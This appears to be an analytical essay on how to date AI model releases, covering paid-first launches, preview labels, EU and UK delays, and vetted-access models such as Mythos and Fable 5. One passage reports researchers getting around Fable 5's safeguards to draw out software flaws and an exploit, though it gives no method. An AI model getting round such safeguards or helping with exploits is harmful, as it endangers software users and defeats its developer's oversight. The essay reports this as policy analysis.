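OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that artists did not have to give feedback or even use the tool. It said hundreds of artists had helped it decide which features and safeguards to work on, and that it would keep supporting artists through grants and events.

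The reply answers the complaint about labour better than the complaint about control. People can reasonably choose to test a product in exchange for early use of it. But if the developer must approve every video before publication, outsiders see only the results it approves, and they learn much less about the model than they might expect from the number of testers. Artists had had access to Sora for nine months when the leak gave most people their first chance to try a prompt of their own.

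The leak should not count as Sora's release, because it lasted an afternoon and OpenAI had not agreed to it. But it shows how weak a tester programme's access limits can be, since a handful of people with valid accounts were able to let others in.

### Gemini 4 Carbon

Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index in late October 2026, with a score of 59, while only selected cyber defenders could use it. Artificial Analysis is a firm that tests models from many developers. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that the model had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

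Google said it was being cautious. It was taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of new models and wanted to adjust its safeguards before a wide release. KIberblick pointed out that in the meantime outsiders couldn't check most of Google's claims, such as a fall of almost 80% in serious misbehaviour alerts during internal use. Google had also run its three security benchmarks without the safeguards it planned to put in the product, so its score of 88.2% on SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding vulnerabilities, may be higher than customers could get.

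Google opened Gemini 4 Carbon more widely on 10 November, 13 days after announcing it, to "developers, enterprises, scientists, and consumers" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Subscribers using it in Search had a daily limit. Keverenge reports that Google still recommended the older Argon for most coding and office work, because Carbon uses more tokens to explore a problem and check its answers.

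The 13-day wait was short compared with the 175 days for DALL·E 2, and it made little difference to most people who saw the ranking in October. However, a record of the best model on sale should not include Carbon until 10 November. The 13 days may also understate some outsiders' head start. Google has not said when government testers first received Carbon, and Wiz was finding vulnerabilities with Argon 55 days before that model's general release.

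## What do paid-first launches and preview labels change?

When Google put Gemini 4 Carbon on sale in November 2026, people needed an expensive subscription to use it in the Gemini app. Programmers could pay by the token instead, so someone with a little technical skill could have asked it a few questions for pennies. The subscription requirement therefore limited convenient access to Carbon much more than it limited access overall.

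### Why paying users come first

OpenAI launched deep research, a ChatGPT feature that spends 5 to 30 minutes searching the web and then writes a report, on 2 February 2025. It started with Pro subscribers, who could make 100 queries a month. OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) gave two reasons for this paid-first launch. Each query took a lot of computing power, and the company wanted time to monitor the release and test it further. Subscribers to the cheaper Plus plan would get the feature in about a month if the safety checks went well.

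Plus subscribers got deep research on 25 February, 23 days after launch. Willison (2025) noted that they paid $20 a month and could make 10 queries, while Pro subscribers paid $200 and could now make 120. On 24 April, OpenAI raised the limits to 25 for Plus and 250 for Pro, and gave free users five queries a month. It could do this because it had built a lighter version on a smaller model, o4-mini. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI supercharges ChatGPT with Deep Research mode for free users* described this version as an attempt to reduce the load from heavy use. Free users got only the lighter version, so after 81 days they still didn't have the model that Pro subscribers had used in February.

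OpenAI did not mention revenue, but its query limits suggest that money mattered. In February, Plus subscribers paid $2 for each query they were allowed, and Pro subscribers paid $1.67. After the April change, both paid 80 cents. These aren't real prices, because the subscriptions covered many other features, but OpenAI seems to have allotted queries roughly in proportion to what people paid.

When deep research launched in February, it ran on a version of o3 that OpenAI had adapted for web browsing and data analysis. Pro subscribers were therefore using o3 in some form 44 days after OpenAI announced it and 73 days before the company released it under its own name.

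A launch can also be paid-first for one feature and nearly free for another. OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, including a voice mode that could converse in real time. VentureBeat reported that text and image input began reaching paying subscribers and API customers that day. Free users also began getting access, though Plus subscribers could send up to five times as many messages. The new voice mode would start arriving "in the coming weeks", according to Axios' *OpenAI debuts new model with enhanced real-time voice abilities* (2024).

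GPT-4o's voice mode started reaching users 78 days later, on 30 July, and only "a small group" of Plus subscribers got it. ForkLog reported that OpenAI notified the people it had included and planned to reach all subscribers in the autumn. At that stage users needed a Plus subscription and also had to be selected by OpenAI, which made the voice test more like a trusted-tester programme than a paid tier. If a database gives 13 May as GPT-4o's release date, that date is correct only for text, since voice came months later.

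### What the labels promise

Many developers also label a new model "experimental", "preview" or "generally available". Google has published definitions of its labels for programmers, and in early 2025 it warned them not to use experimental models in finished products that customers rely on. It could replace one experimental model with another without notice, and did not guarantee that any would become stable.

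In its 2026 documentation, Google makes a stronger promise about previews. Programmers may use them in production, and Google will give at least two weeks' notice before withdrawing one. Previews usually cost money and may have tighter rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given time. A stable model, which Google also calls generally available, "usually" doesn't change, and Google recommends using one for most finished products.

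These definitions describe a model's reliability, not who can use it. Google's early-2025 page described its experimental models as "available for all users", but the same page offered Gemini 2.0's experimental speech and image generation only to people on an approved list. Even a model labelled "generally available" can be restricted. Google gave Gemini Ultra that label while still choosing which cloud customers could use it. Anyone dating a release therefore has to check who was allowed to use the model, rather than rely on its label.

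The labels are not a very good guide to how long a model will last, either. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro as a preview on 18 November 2025. From 21 January 2026, API requests for Google's latest Pro model went to this preview. Google shut it down on 9 March, after 111 days and with only 11 days' notice, and redirected requests for it to another preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google's API changelog lists no generally available version of Gemini 3 Pro.

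Gemini 3.7 Flash, a lighter model, had an even shorter run, even though Google labelled it generally available. It launched on 13 August 2026 with an introductory price that was supposed to last until the end of the year. On 8 October, 56 days later, Google started sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

A model can also stop being generally available without being shut down. On 18 September 2026, Google limited API access to its Gemini 2.5 models to people who were already using them, in order to preserve capacity. Google said the models were "not deprecated".

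So a list of only generally available models would leave out Gemini 3 Pro. It would also make it look as if Google brought out only lighter general-purpose models on its API in the 483 days between Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025 and Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro: 84 days from experimental to generally available

Google used all three labels for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025.

| Date | Day | What Google did |
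|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Opened an experimental version in AI Studio, its website for developers, and to paying users of the Gemini app |
| 29 March | 4 | Began opening it to free users of the app |
| 4 April | 10 | Started a paid public preview in the API |
| 6 May | 42 | Replaced the preview with a new version |
| 5 June | 72 | Released another new version as a preview |
| 17 June | 84 | Made the 5 June version generally available |
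| 26 June | 93 | Shut down the experimental version |

By the definition used here, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached general availability on 25 March, because its first launch was open to the public. Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, invited developers to start experimenting in AI Studio that day, and Google did not choose who got access.

People with free accounts in the app waited four more days. When Google gave them access, it wrote in a post that Thurrott reproduced that its TPUs (the chips it designs for AI) "are running hot". Engadget's *Google's new experimental AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now available* reported that Google gave free users tighter limits than subscribers. A developer that is short of computing power can give everyone access and limit how much each person uses.

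Google seems to have offered the same model under two labels for a while. The preview it started selling on 4 April had the same March date in its name as the experimental version. Paying customers got higher rate limits with the preview, while the experimental version stayed free with lower limits. In this case, the labels mostly indicated the price and rate limits.

In May, Google changed the model and its label separately. It released an updated version on 6 May and automatically switched programmers who were using the March preview to it. The Gemini app did not notify its users of the update, according to 9to5Google (2025). A couple of days later, Google changed the label on the app's 2.5 models from "experimental" to "preview", and told 9to5Google that these were "just name changes".

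The step to general availability also changed only the label. Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, told developers that the model had "no changes" from the 5 June preview. On 17 June, customers gained Google's assurance that the model was stable enough to build on. Several companies, including Snap, had already been using the latest versions in production for weeks, according to Doshi (2025) in *We're expanding our Gemini 2.5 family of models*.

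The 84 days therefore measure how long Google took to settle on a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, not how long anyone waited for access. The version that became generally available had already been open to developers for 12 days. Google Cloud's list of stable models nonetheless gives 17 June as the model's "release date". A researcher who copied that date would date public access to Gemini 2.5 Pro almost three months too late.

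### The missing safety report

People publicly disputed what "experimental" meant because Google had promised to publish safety information about its models. In July 2023, Google and other developers pledged at the White House to publish reports on major public releases more powerful than existing models. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, pointed to similar promises Google made under a G7 code of conduct in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. But Google did not publish a model card when it launched Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it claimed led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".

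Google told Fortune on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google considered the release experimental. It would release the model in a limited way, collect feedback and improve it, then publish a model card at the production launch. A few days earlier, however, Google had opened the model to all of the app's free users, whom TIME put at hundreds of millions.

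Google published a short model card on 16 April. Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called it "meager". According to Fortune, Google said any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments was "inaccurate" and promised a technical report when the final version came out.

On 28 April Google updated the card with a 17-page document describing specific tests. Google concluded that the model had made significant but not yet dangerous progress in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. When it announced general availability on 17 June, Google linked to a technical report, as it had promised.

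This did not satisfy the critics. On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published an open letter from about 60 UK parliamentarians to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) argued that a model anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense", whatever its label. The signatories wanted Google to adopt that definition, set a timeline for future safety reports, name the outside organisations testing each model, and say when the testing took place.

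In *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*, Nolan (2025) reports Google's reply that it was keeping its commitments and stood by its testing and reporting. Google also gave TIME some of the names it had previously withheld, saying that the UK's AI Security Institute, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had received the model. The statements that Fortune and TIME quoted did not define deployment.

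Whether the model card was late depends on what counts as the release.

| If Google released the model when... | Release date | Short card, 16 April | Longer card, 28 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| the public could first use it | 25 March | 22 days late | 34 days late |
| free users of the app could use it | 29 March | 18 days late | 30 days late |
| the paid preview began | 4 April | 12 days late | 24 days late |
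| Google called it generally available | 17 June | 62 days early | 50 days early |

The critics must be using "release" to mean the first day of public access. Google's explanation works only if "release" means something like the day the company considers a model ready for production. On that reading, Google was well ahead of schedule. The passages that Nolan and Kahn quote from the pledges don't set a deadline for the reports, so they don't settle the dispute.

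The definition of release also affects whether the British government could have tested the model beforehand. Google told TIME that it shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the AI Security Institute only after 25 March. If Google released the model in June, the institute had a chance to examine it first. By the critics' definition, hundreds of millions of people may have had access before the institute did.

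Google's position has some merit, because it was still changing the model and a detailed report on the March version would have been partly out of date by 6 May. But Doshi said Google had already run safety tests, so it could have published the results in March and revised them later, as it did with the card in April.

The critics' definition also fits Google's language better. Kavukcuoglu called the experimental model "our first 2.5 release", and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* notes that Gemini 2.0 Pro "was released as an experimental model only". If a safety report were due only when a model became generally available, Google would never have owed one for Gemini 3 Pro, which it offered to the public for 111 days. The pledge is meant to inform people about risk, so it makes more sense to define release as the date they can start using the model.

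One of the critics' complaints doesn't depend on when the model counts as released. PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* describes the late model card as a breach of the "spirit" of the Seoul pledge, but says Google "explicitly" broke the pledge by not telling reporters whether governments had tested the model. Google had promised to explain how outsiders were involved in assessing its models, but it didn't confirm until August that the AI Security Institute had received this one.

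A month before Google's launch, OpenAI had called the Pro-only stage of deep research a "limited release" and said it would publish a system card when it widened access to Plus subscribers. It did both on 25 February. OpenAI's position is easier to defend than Google's explanation because a $200 subscription and a cap of 100 queries did limit use. Still, anyone in a supported country could buy that subscription, and people who did so on the first day used deep research for 23 days before OpenAI published the system card.

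## How much later do models reach the EU and the UK?

Every launch described so far depended on the developer's list of supported countries. European countries have sometimes been missing from these lists, as when OpenAI launched Sora. In June 2026, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a policy research organisation, published *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which counts how often this happens. The study covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compares each with its US release.

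| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Share of releases that developers delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Same share for Meta alone | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delays to the highest-ranked model of the time | One, of 71 days | None |

The last row uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score for a model's general ability that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. It is a useful check because every release counts equally in the percentages, whether a developer's flagship or a minor model.

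Nearly nine in ten releases reached the EU on time, so the typical release had no delay there. Because Meta's rate of late releases was so high, the combined rate for the other three developers must have been below 11%.

The percentages measure how many releases were delayed, not how long the delays lasted, and they count models that arrived weeks late together with models that never arrived. GovAI examined the causes of 68 delays and non-releases. That total probably counts a model twice if it was late in both places, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, which add up to nearly 68. Dividing 68 by 375, which gives 18%, would therefore probably overstate the share of models that were late.

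### Claude 3 Opus: 71 days or none

Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the only top-ranked model to be delayed. Anthropic released it in the United States on 4 March 2024, and programmers in the EU could use it through the API the same day. But Anthropic didn't open Claude's website to people in the EU until 14 May (Anthropic's *Claude is now available in Europe* (2024)). Until then, people in the EU needed the API or a VPN, a service that can make someone appear to be in another country, to use Claude, according to The Decoder, an AI news site.

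The lag is therefore 71 days for the website and zero for the API. By the definition used here, Opus was generally available in the EU on 4 March.

Zero days seems the better figure for a study of when a capability reached Europe. European companies could build Opus into their products from the first day, and anyone with some programming skill could use it for good or bad purposes. The 71 days are more useful for studying when ordinary Europeans could talk to the best chatbot. Their wait for Claude's website was longer than that, because it had been open to Americans since 2023 with earlier models. A record of Claude 3 Opus can't include the earlier part of the wait because the model did not exist yet.

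The website was probably late for legal reasons. heise online's *Claude now also available in Europe* noted that media reports attributed the delay to Europe's stricter data protection rules. The Decoder reported that when the website opened, Anthropic changed its terms to make its Irish subsidiary legally responsible for European users' personal data. With an API, the business that builds a product usually carries the main responsibility for its users' data, which may be why Anthropic could sell access to the model in Europe sooner that way.

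### How long the delays lasted

GovAI's summary gives a length only for the Opus delay. Launch dates for three other products suggest that delays that attract attention often last two to three months.

| Product | Open launch in the US | UK | EU | Wait in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard | 10 May 2023 | 10 May 2023 | 13 July 2023 | 64 days |
| Claude 3 Opus, website | 4 March 2024 | 4 March 2024 | 14 May 2024 | 71 days |
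| OpenAI's Sora | 9 December 2024 | 28 February 2025 | 28 February 2025 | 81 days |
| Meta's Muse | September 2026 | 24 November 2026 | 7 December 2026 | 68 to 97 days |

Muse is an AI agent that can, for example, book a ski weekend or find clothes from videos the user has saved (Meta, *Meet Muse*, 2026). The US and UK dates come from Sina's *Meta旗下AI智能体应用Muse登陆欧盟地区App Store* (2026), which gives only the month for the US.

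These four cases are not a fair sample, because all of them eventually arrived and journalists are less likely to write about a delay of a few days. The figure for Bard also depends on the starting point. The wait in the EU was 114 days if counted from 21 March 2023, when the American and British waitlist opened.

### Why models arrived late

GovAI judged that regulation was the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. In nine others the main cause was something else, such as a shortage of computing power, a lack of support for local languages or a product that wasn't ready. GovAI does not assign the remaining three to either group in its summary.

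Data protection law was the biggest regulatory barrier, especially where developers trained models on personal data. The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), limits what organisations may do with information about identifiable people. GovAI also found that models handling images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than models handling text.

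Google's Bard is an example of such a delay. Google had planned to launch it in the EU in June 2023, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission, Google's main EU data regulator, said it had received no detailed briefing. It also had not seen Google's assessment of the risks to people's data, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Google then let users see how it used their data, opt out of some uses, and control whether it kept their conversations. Google also agreed to review Bard and report to the regulator three months after launch, according to the law firm Akin Gump (2023).

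This was a regulatory delay, but Google might have shortened it by preparing the paperwork earlier. Europeans also gained something from the wait, which a count of late releases doesn't measure. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute reports that John Lidiard, one of the study's authors, argued that policymakers should take delays into account when they design and apply AI rules. That seems right, provided they also consider what the rules achieve.

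In 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on Europeans' data after the Irish regulator objected. It then chose not to launch in Europe a Llama model that could handle images, audio and video, blaming the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. Meta was lobbying over the same rules, and drafted an open letter that more than 50 companies signed. Its explanation may well be true, but Meta wanted the rules changed, which gave it a reason to blame them for its delays.

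This matters because GovAI worked from public sources, where the best evidence is often the developers' own explanations. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and says that a delay may have causes other than the main one. I would be surprised if better evidence overturned the finding that regulation mattered in most cases, but the split of 56 to 9 could easily change.

Comparing the EU with the UK suggests that delays depend on how the law is enforced as well as what it says. The UK kept broadly similar data protection rules after leaving the EU, yet developers delayed fewer models there. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to clarify how they apply to language models.

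Evidence from other countries is mixed. Brazil's data protection law draws heavily on the GDPR, and its regulator also temporarily stopped Meta from training AI on users' data. The regulator noted that Meta had notified Europeans of the change by email and in its apps, but had not told Brazilians directly. The regulator lifted the suspension after Meta made changes, and Meta launched its AI assistant in Brazil in October 2024, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024). Brazil's case supports GovAI's view that data protection law is a real barrier.

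Canadian programmers had to wait for Claude 3 Opus when European ones did not, although Canada is outside the EU. Anthropic opened Claude's website, iPhone app and API in Canada on the same day, some time after Claude 3 came out in the United States. It later launched in Brazil in the same way. American developers often start at home and add countries gradually, so some of Europe's delays might have happened under any law, but a comparison of only the US, the EU and the UK can't show how many.

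### The change in 2026

Delays became less common over the period GovAI studied. Developers had turned from research groups into businesses with legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and regulators had explained more clearly what they expected. GovAI found no publicly released model that a developer delayed or withheld in the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026.

However, developers released some models, including Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind, only to organisations they had selected. Public launch dates show no European delay for these models, because the American public can't use them either, but European institutions can still get access later. ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency whose job is to prepare for what such models can do, got access to Mythos 5 three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews'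 *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). That was longer than the wait for Claude 3 Opus on the web.

GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than regulation. OpenAI began GPT-5.6 with a limited preview for trusted partners at the US government's request, according to an OpenAI statement quoted by Proton. Proton, a Swiss software company that competes with American ones, warned that European businesses could lose access. US export controls also led Anthropic to withdraw Fable and Mythos temporarily.

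GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed a model. But the Act's provisions on general-purpose AI had applied for only the last ten months of the study, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the researchers' warning that enforcement might create barriers later.

Apple has already held back a product over another law, the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest technology platforms to give competitors fairer access. In June 2026 Apple said it would keep Siri AI, its new assistant, off iPhones and iPads in the EU because regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying. It gave no launch date (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*). The EU blamed Apple (ABC News, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for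 delaying European Union rollout*).

Siri AI was still missing in October. Van Genabith reported in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (2026) that Bloomberg's Mark Gurman saw the delay as an attempt to pressure Brussels and expected it to last about five more months at best. Apple was also holding the assistant back in China, as Chen noted in *Siri AI for iPhones and iPads will be delayed indefinitely* (2026), so the Digital Markets Act can't explain all of the product's regional delays.

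GovAI's study covers four developers, including Meta but not Apple. Meta's Muse app reached Europeans months after it reached Americans. Levytam (2026), in *Meta's Muse AI Agent Arrives on the App Store in the EU*, found the app listed in Germany, France and Italy on 7 December. Muse is an app built around an AI model, so whether it ends the run of on-time releases depends on whether we count models or the products people use. The same question arises with Claude 3 Opus.

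## Is a model released when only vetted organisations can use it?

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had decided "not to release" the model for general availability, and also that it had decided "to release the model to a small number of partners". Both statements are true in ordinary English. The model was not generally available, because Anthropic chose every organisation that could use it. But those organisations were already using it to find flaws in software that the public depends on, as Wiz was with Gemini 4 Argon.

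### Mythos and Fable in 2026

The table counts days from when Anthropic's staff first had Mythos Preview.

| Date | Day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | 0 | Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview |
| 7 April | 42 | It announced the model and gave about 50 organisations access |
| 2 June | 98 | It said it would add about 150 more |
| 9 June | 105 | It opened Claude Fable 5 to the public and gave its existing partners Mythos 5 |
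| 12 June | 108 | It suspended both models after a US government order |
| 26 June | 122 | The government let some US organisations have Mythos 5 back |
| 1 July | 127 | Fable 5 returned worldwide |
| 1 September | 189 | Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners |
| 9 November | 258 | It did the same with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |

Mythos Preview existed shortly before day 0. Early signs in training suggested that it would be unusually capable, so Anthropic, for the first time, spent 24 hours testing whether a model might damage the company's own systems before letting staff use it widely. The system card published on day 42 drew on tests by government organisations and other outside groups, so some outsiders had access to the model before then.

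Those 42 days of internal use convinced Anthropic to restrict the model. Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them, without human help. This skill helps both people who repair software and people who attack it. Anthropic therefore offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

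Anthropic called this programme Project Glasswing. Its *Claude Project Glasswing* describes the arrangement as a "gated research preview" and lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. Partners paid $25 per million input tokens after using up their share of $100 million in credits.

According to a footnote in the system card, Anthropic's decision to restrict the model "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks from its models, and Anthropic had concluded that those risks remained low. The policy did require the company to discuss publicly how such a capable model changed its latest risk report. So Anthropic could have lifted the restriction at any time, and an outsider who knew the policy well would have had little reason to expect a restriction.

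The end of the restriction was no easier to predict. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, said that a general release would need strong safeguards that the company and, as far as it knew, every other developer had "yet to develop". Seven days later Anthropic launched Fable 5 and described the safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". It had been improving them for months, so they were presumably close to ready on 2 June. A release date forecast from that day's post would probably have been much too late.

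The 105 days from internal use to public access also cover more than one model. Fable 5 was a new model, which Anthropic said had the same underlying system as Mythos 5. Anthropic also said users would find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger. The 105 days are therefore roughly how long the public waited for abilities of this level, apart from those that Fable's safeguards blocked. To work out how long Anthropic used Fable 5 itself before releasing it, we would need the date its staff started using that model.

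### Withdrawal after release

Fable 5 was available to the public for three days. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it turned off both models for everyone.

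The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the technique got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. Anthropic said older public models could do the same, and objected to recalling a widely used product over such a narrow problem. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

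This account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, and the government's letter gave no details of its concern. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless requests more often during routine programming, so Fable 5 was slightly more restricted for customers in July than in June.

Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but came back first. The government approved restoring access for some US organisations on 26 June, and Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites reports that about 100 regained it. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. Other Mythos partners, including foreign ones, had to wait while Anthropic discussed their access with the government.

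This leaves two possible release dates for Fable 5. A study of when the public, including would-be attackers, first had the model should use 9 June. A business deciding when it could have relied on the model might prefer 1 July, which makes the wait from Mythos Preview's internal use 127 days instead of 105. The public could use Fable 5 for about 11 of the 30 days after the launch. A database can keep 9 June as the release date and record the suspension separately, but it needs a field for an end date.

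### One model, two levels of access

The suspension applied to the whole model, but a release is harder to date when the developer makes only some of the model's capabilities available.

Anthropic put filters on Fable 5 to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a rival system. When a filter flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is told. Mythos 5 customers got the same underlying model with the cybersecurity filters lifted. Anthropic also planned a programme that would lift the biology and chemistry filters, but not the cybersecurity ones, for selected biologists.

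More than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic said the model performed essentially as well as Mythos 5 in those sessions. But that figure covers all users. Anthropic had set the filters to catch most requests about biology and chemistry, so it had hardly released the new model for a biologist's work. A biologist who bought Fable 5 on launch day would often have received answers from Opus 4.8 instead.

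As with o3, a model and a capability can have different release dates. A capability's release date is the first day an ordinary customer can get a certain level of performance from any public model with the usual safeguards on. Fable 5 was released on 9 June. That is also a reasonable date for its advances in programming, but not for Mythos-level cybersecurity, which remained available only to vetted organisations.

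Anthropic continued the arrangement with the 5.2 models, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It also affects test scores. On a benchmark of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which attributes such gaps to Fable's safeguards. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic published only the Mythos 5.2 score. The same table lists cybersecurity scores for Opus 5.5, an ordinary public model, "without safeguards". A reader who assumed these scores described publicly available products would assign a public release date to abilities that most customers couldn't use.

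Judging by the Opus 5.5 scores, the split is no longer confined to the strongest models. Security teams can apply for advanced cybersecurity abilities on Opus 5.5 and the smaller Sonnet 5.5. Both models are public, but customers need approval to use these abilities.

A capability can also become public without a launch, if people learn to get around the safeguards. The government apparently feared this about Fable 5. If Anthropic was right that older public models could do everything in Amazon's report, the technique made no new capability public. But a method that defeated the filters across a wide range of cybersecurity tasks would make the capability available to anyone who knew the method. When Anthropic redeployed Fable 5, it said no one had found such a method, but it expected that someone eventually would.

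### OpenAI's cyber models and GPT-5.6

OpenAI usually put the public model first and the gated one second.

| Gated model | Preview began | What the public could use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Cyber | 14 April 2026 | GPT-5.4, with stricter safeguards, was already available |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 7 May 2026 | GPT-5.5, with stricter safeguards, had come out two weeks earlier |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | 26 June 2026 | The same models, from 9 July |

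In February, OpenAI had started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Members verify their identity, and OpenAI's models then refuse fewer of their requests for help with security work. A week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI said it would expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, which the company had fine-tuned to accept more security tasks. Only members who passed further checks could use it.

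GPT-5.5-Cyber followed the same pattern. OpenAI did not intend the first preview to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, and had mainly trained it to be more permissive. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access:

- Ordinary customers use GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders use GPT-5.5 with fewer refusals, for jobs such as reviewing code and checking that a repair works.
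- A smaller group uses GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems.

The middle level has no single launch date that applies to all its users. A security analyst might use GPT-5.5 for a month, receive approval, and find the next day that the model will do a task it used to refuse. The analyst gained that capability on the day of approval, although OpenAI released nothing that day.

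OpenAI's programme is also a borderline case for the definition of general availability. An automatic identity check that anyone could pass wouldn't count as selection, much like the age limit on Gemini 4 Carbon in Google Search. But the programme is meant for people doing legitimate security work, and OpenAI approves each member, so access is still gated, though open to a much wider group than Glasswing.

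GPT-5.6 was different because the US government asked OpenAI to restrict it before launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the request came from two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology. It called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 companies got access on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved them, while OpenAI said only that it had told the government about their participation.

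According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI treated the limit as voluntary, whereas Anthropic had received an order. But OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept good tools from users, including the people defending computer systems. OpenAI also said in the post that it was releasing the model in phases because its own tests could not cover every way people might use it. The government's request may therefore have lengthened a preview that OpenAI would have held in some form anyway.

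The public got access on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began, though the rollout could take another 24 hours to reach everyone, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here, with a trio of options* (2026). Unlike Anthropic's filters, the preview held back everything, including the two lighter models. OpenAI described one of these, Terra, as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price, so the public already had most of Terra's general abilities during the wait. The wait for Sol, the strongest of the three, also delayed public access to new capabilities.

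### Who benefits from a gated preview?

Anthropic argues for gating Mythos Preview on the grounds that defenders need a head start. If a model can find flaws faster than people can fix them, an immediate public release lets attackers find the same flaws before they are fixed. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic's main worry was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, and that this was a primary reason for the restricted launch.

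Partners used the head start to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, according to Anthropic, but repairs were much slower. WaveSpeedAI, a company that sells access to AI models, reported that only 97 of 1,596 flaws disclosed to software maintainers, or about 6%, had been patched by 22 May, 45 days into the programme. Some repairs may have been under way, but a head start protects users only once the repairs reach them. Anthropic acknowledged that checking, disclosing and patching flaws had become the bottleneck, and said it would shift more of its support to that work.

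The length of the head start isn't entirely up to Anthropic either, because it ends when someone offers similar abilities without adequate safeguards. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI presented GPT-5.6 Sol 24 days later and called it competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of exploiting flaws. Sol had safeguards, and it may not have matched Mythos Preview overall, since in OpenAI's tests it did not produce a complete attack on either of two web browsers by itself. Even so, a defender who counted on at least six months would have been taking a risk.

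One objection to gating is that it favours large companies. Glasswing's first partners included several of the richest companies in the world, and a security firm in the programme can offer customers something a competitor outside it can't. Anthropic replies that it chose partners whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of the organisations it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also pledged $4 million to open-source security groups, and the ban on using Mythos Preview for other kinds of work limited what partners could gain from it.

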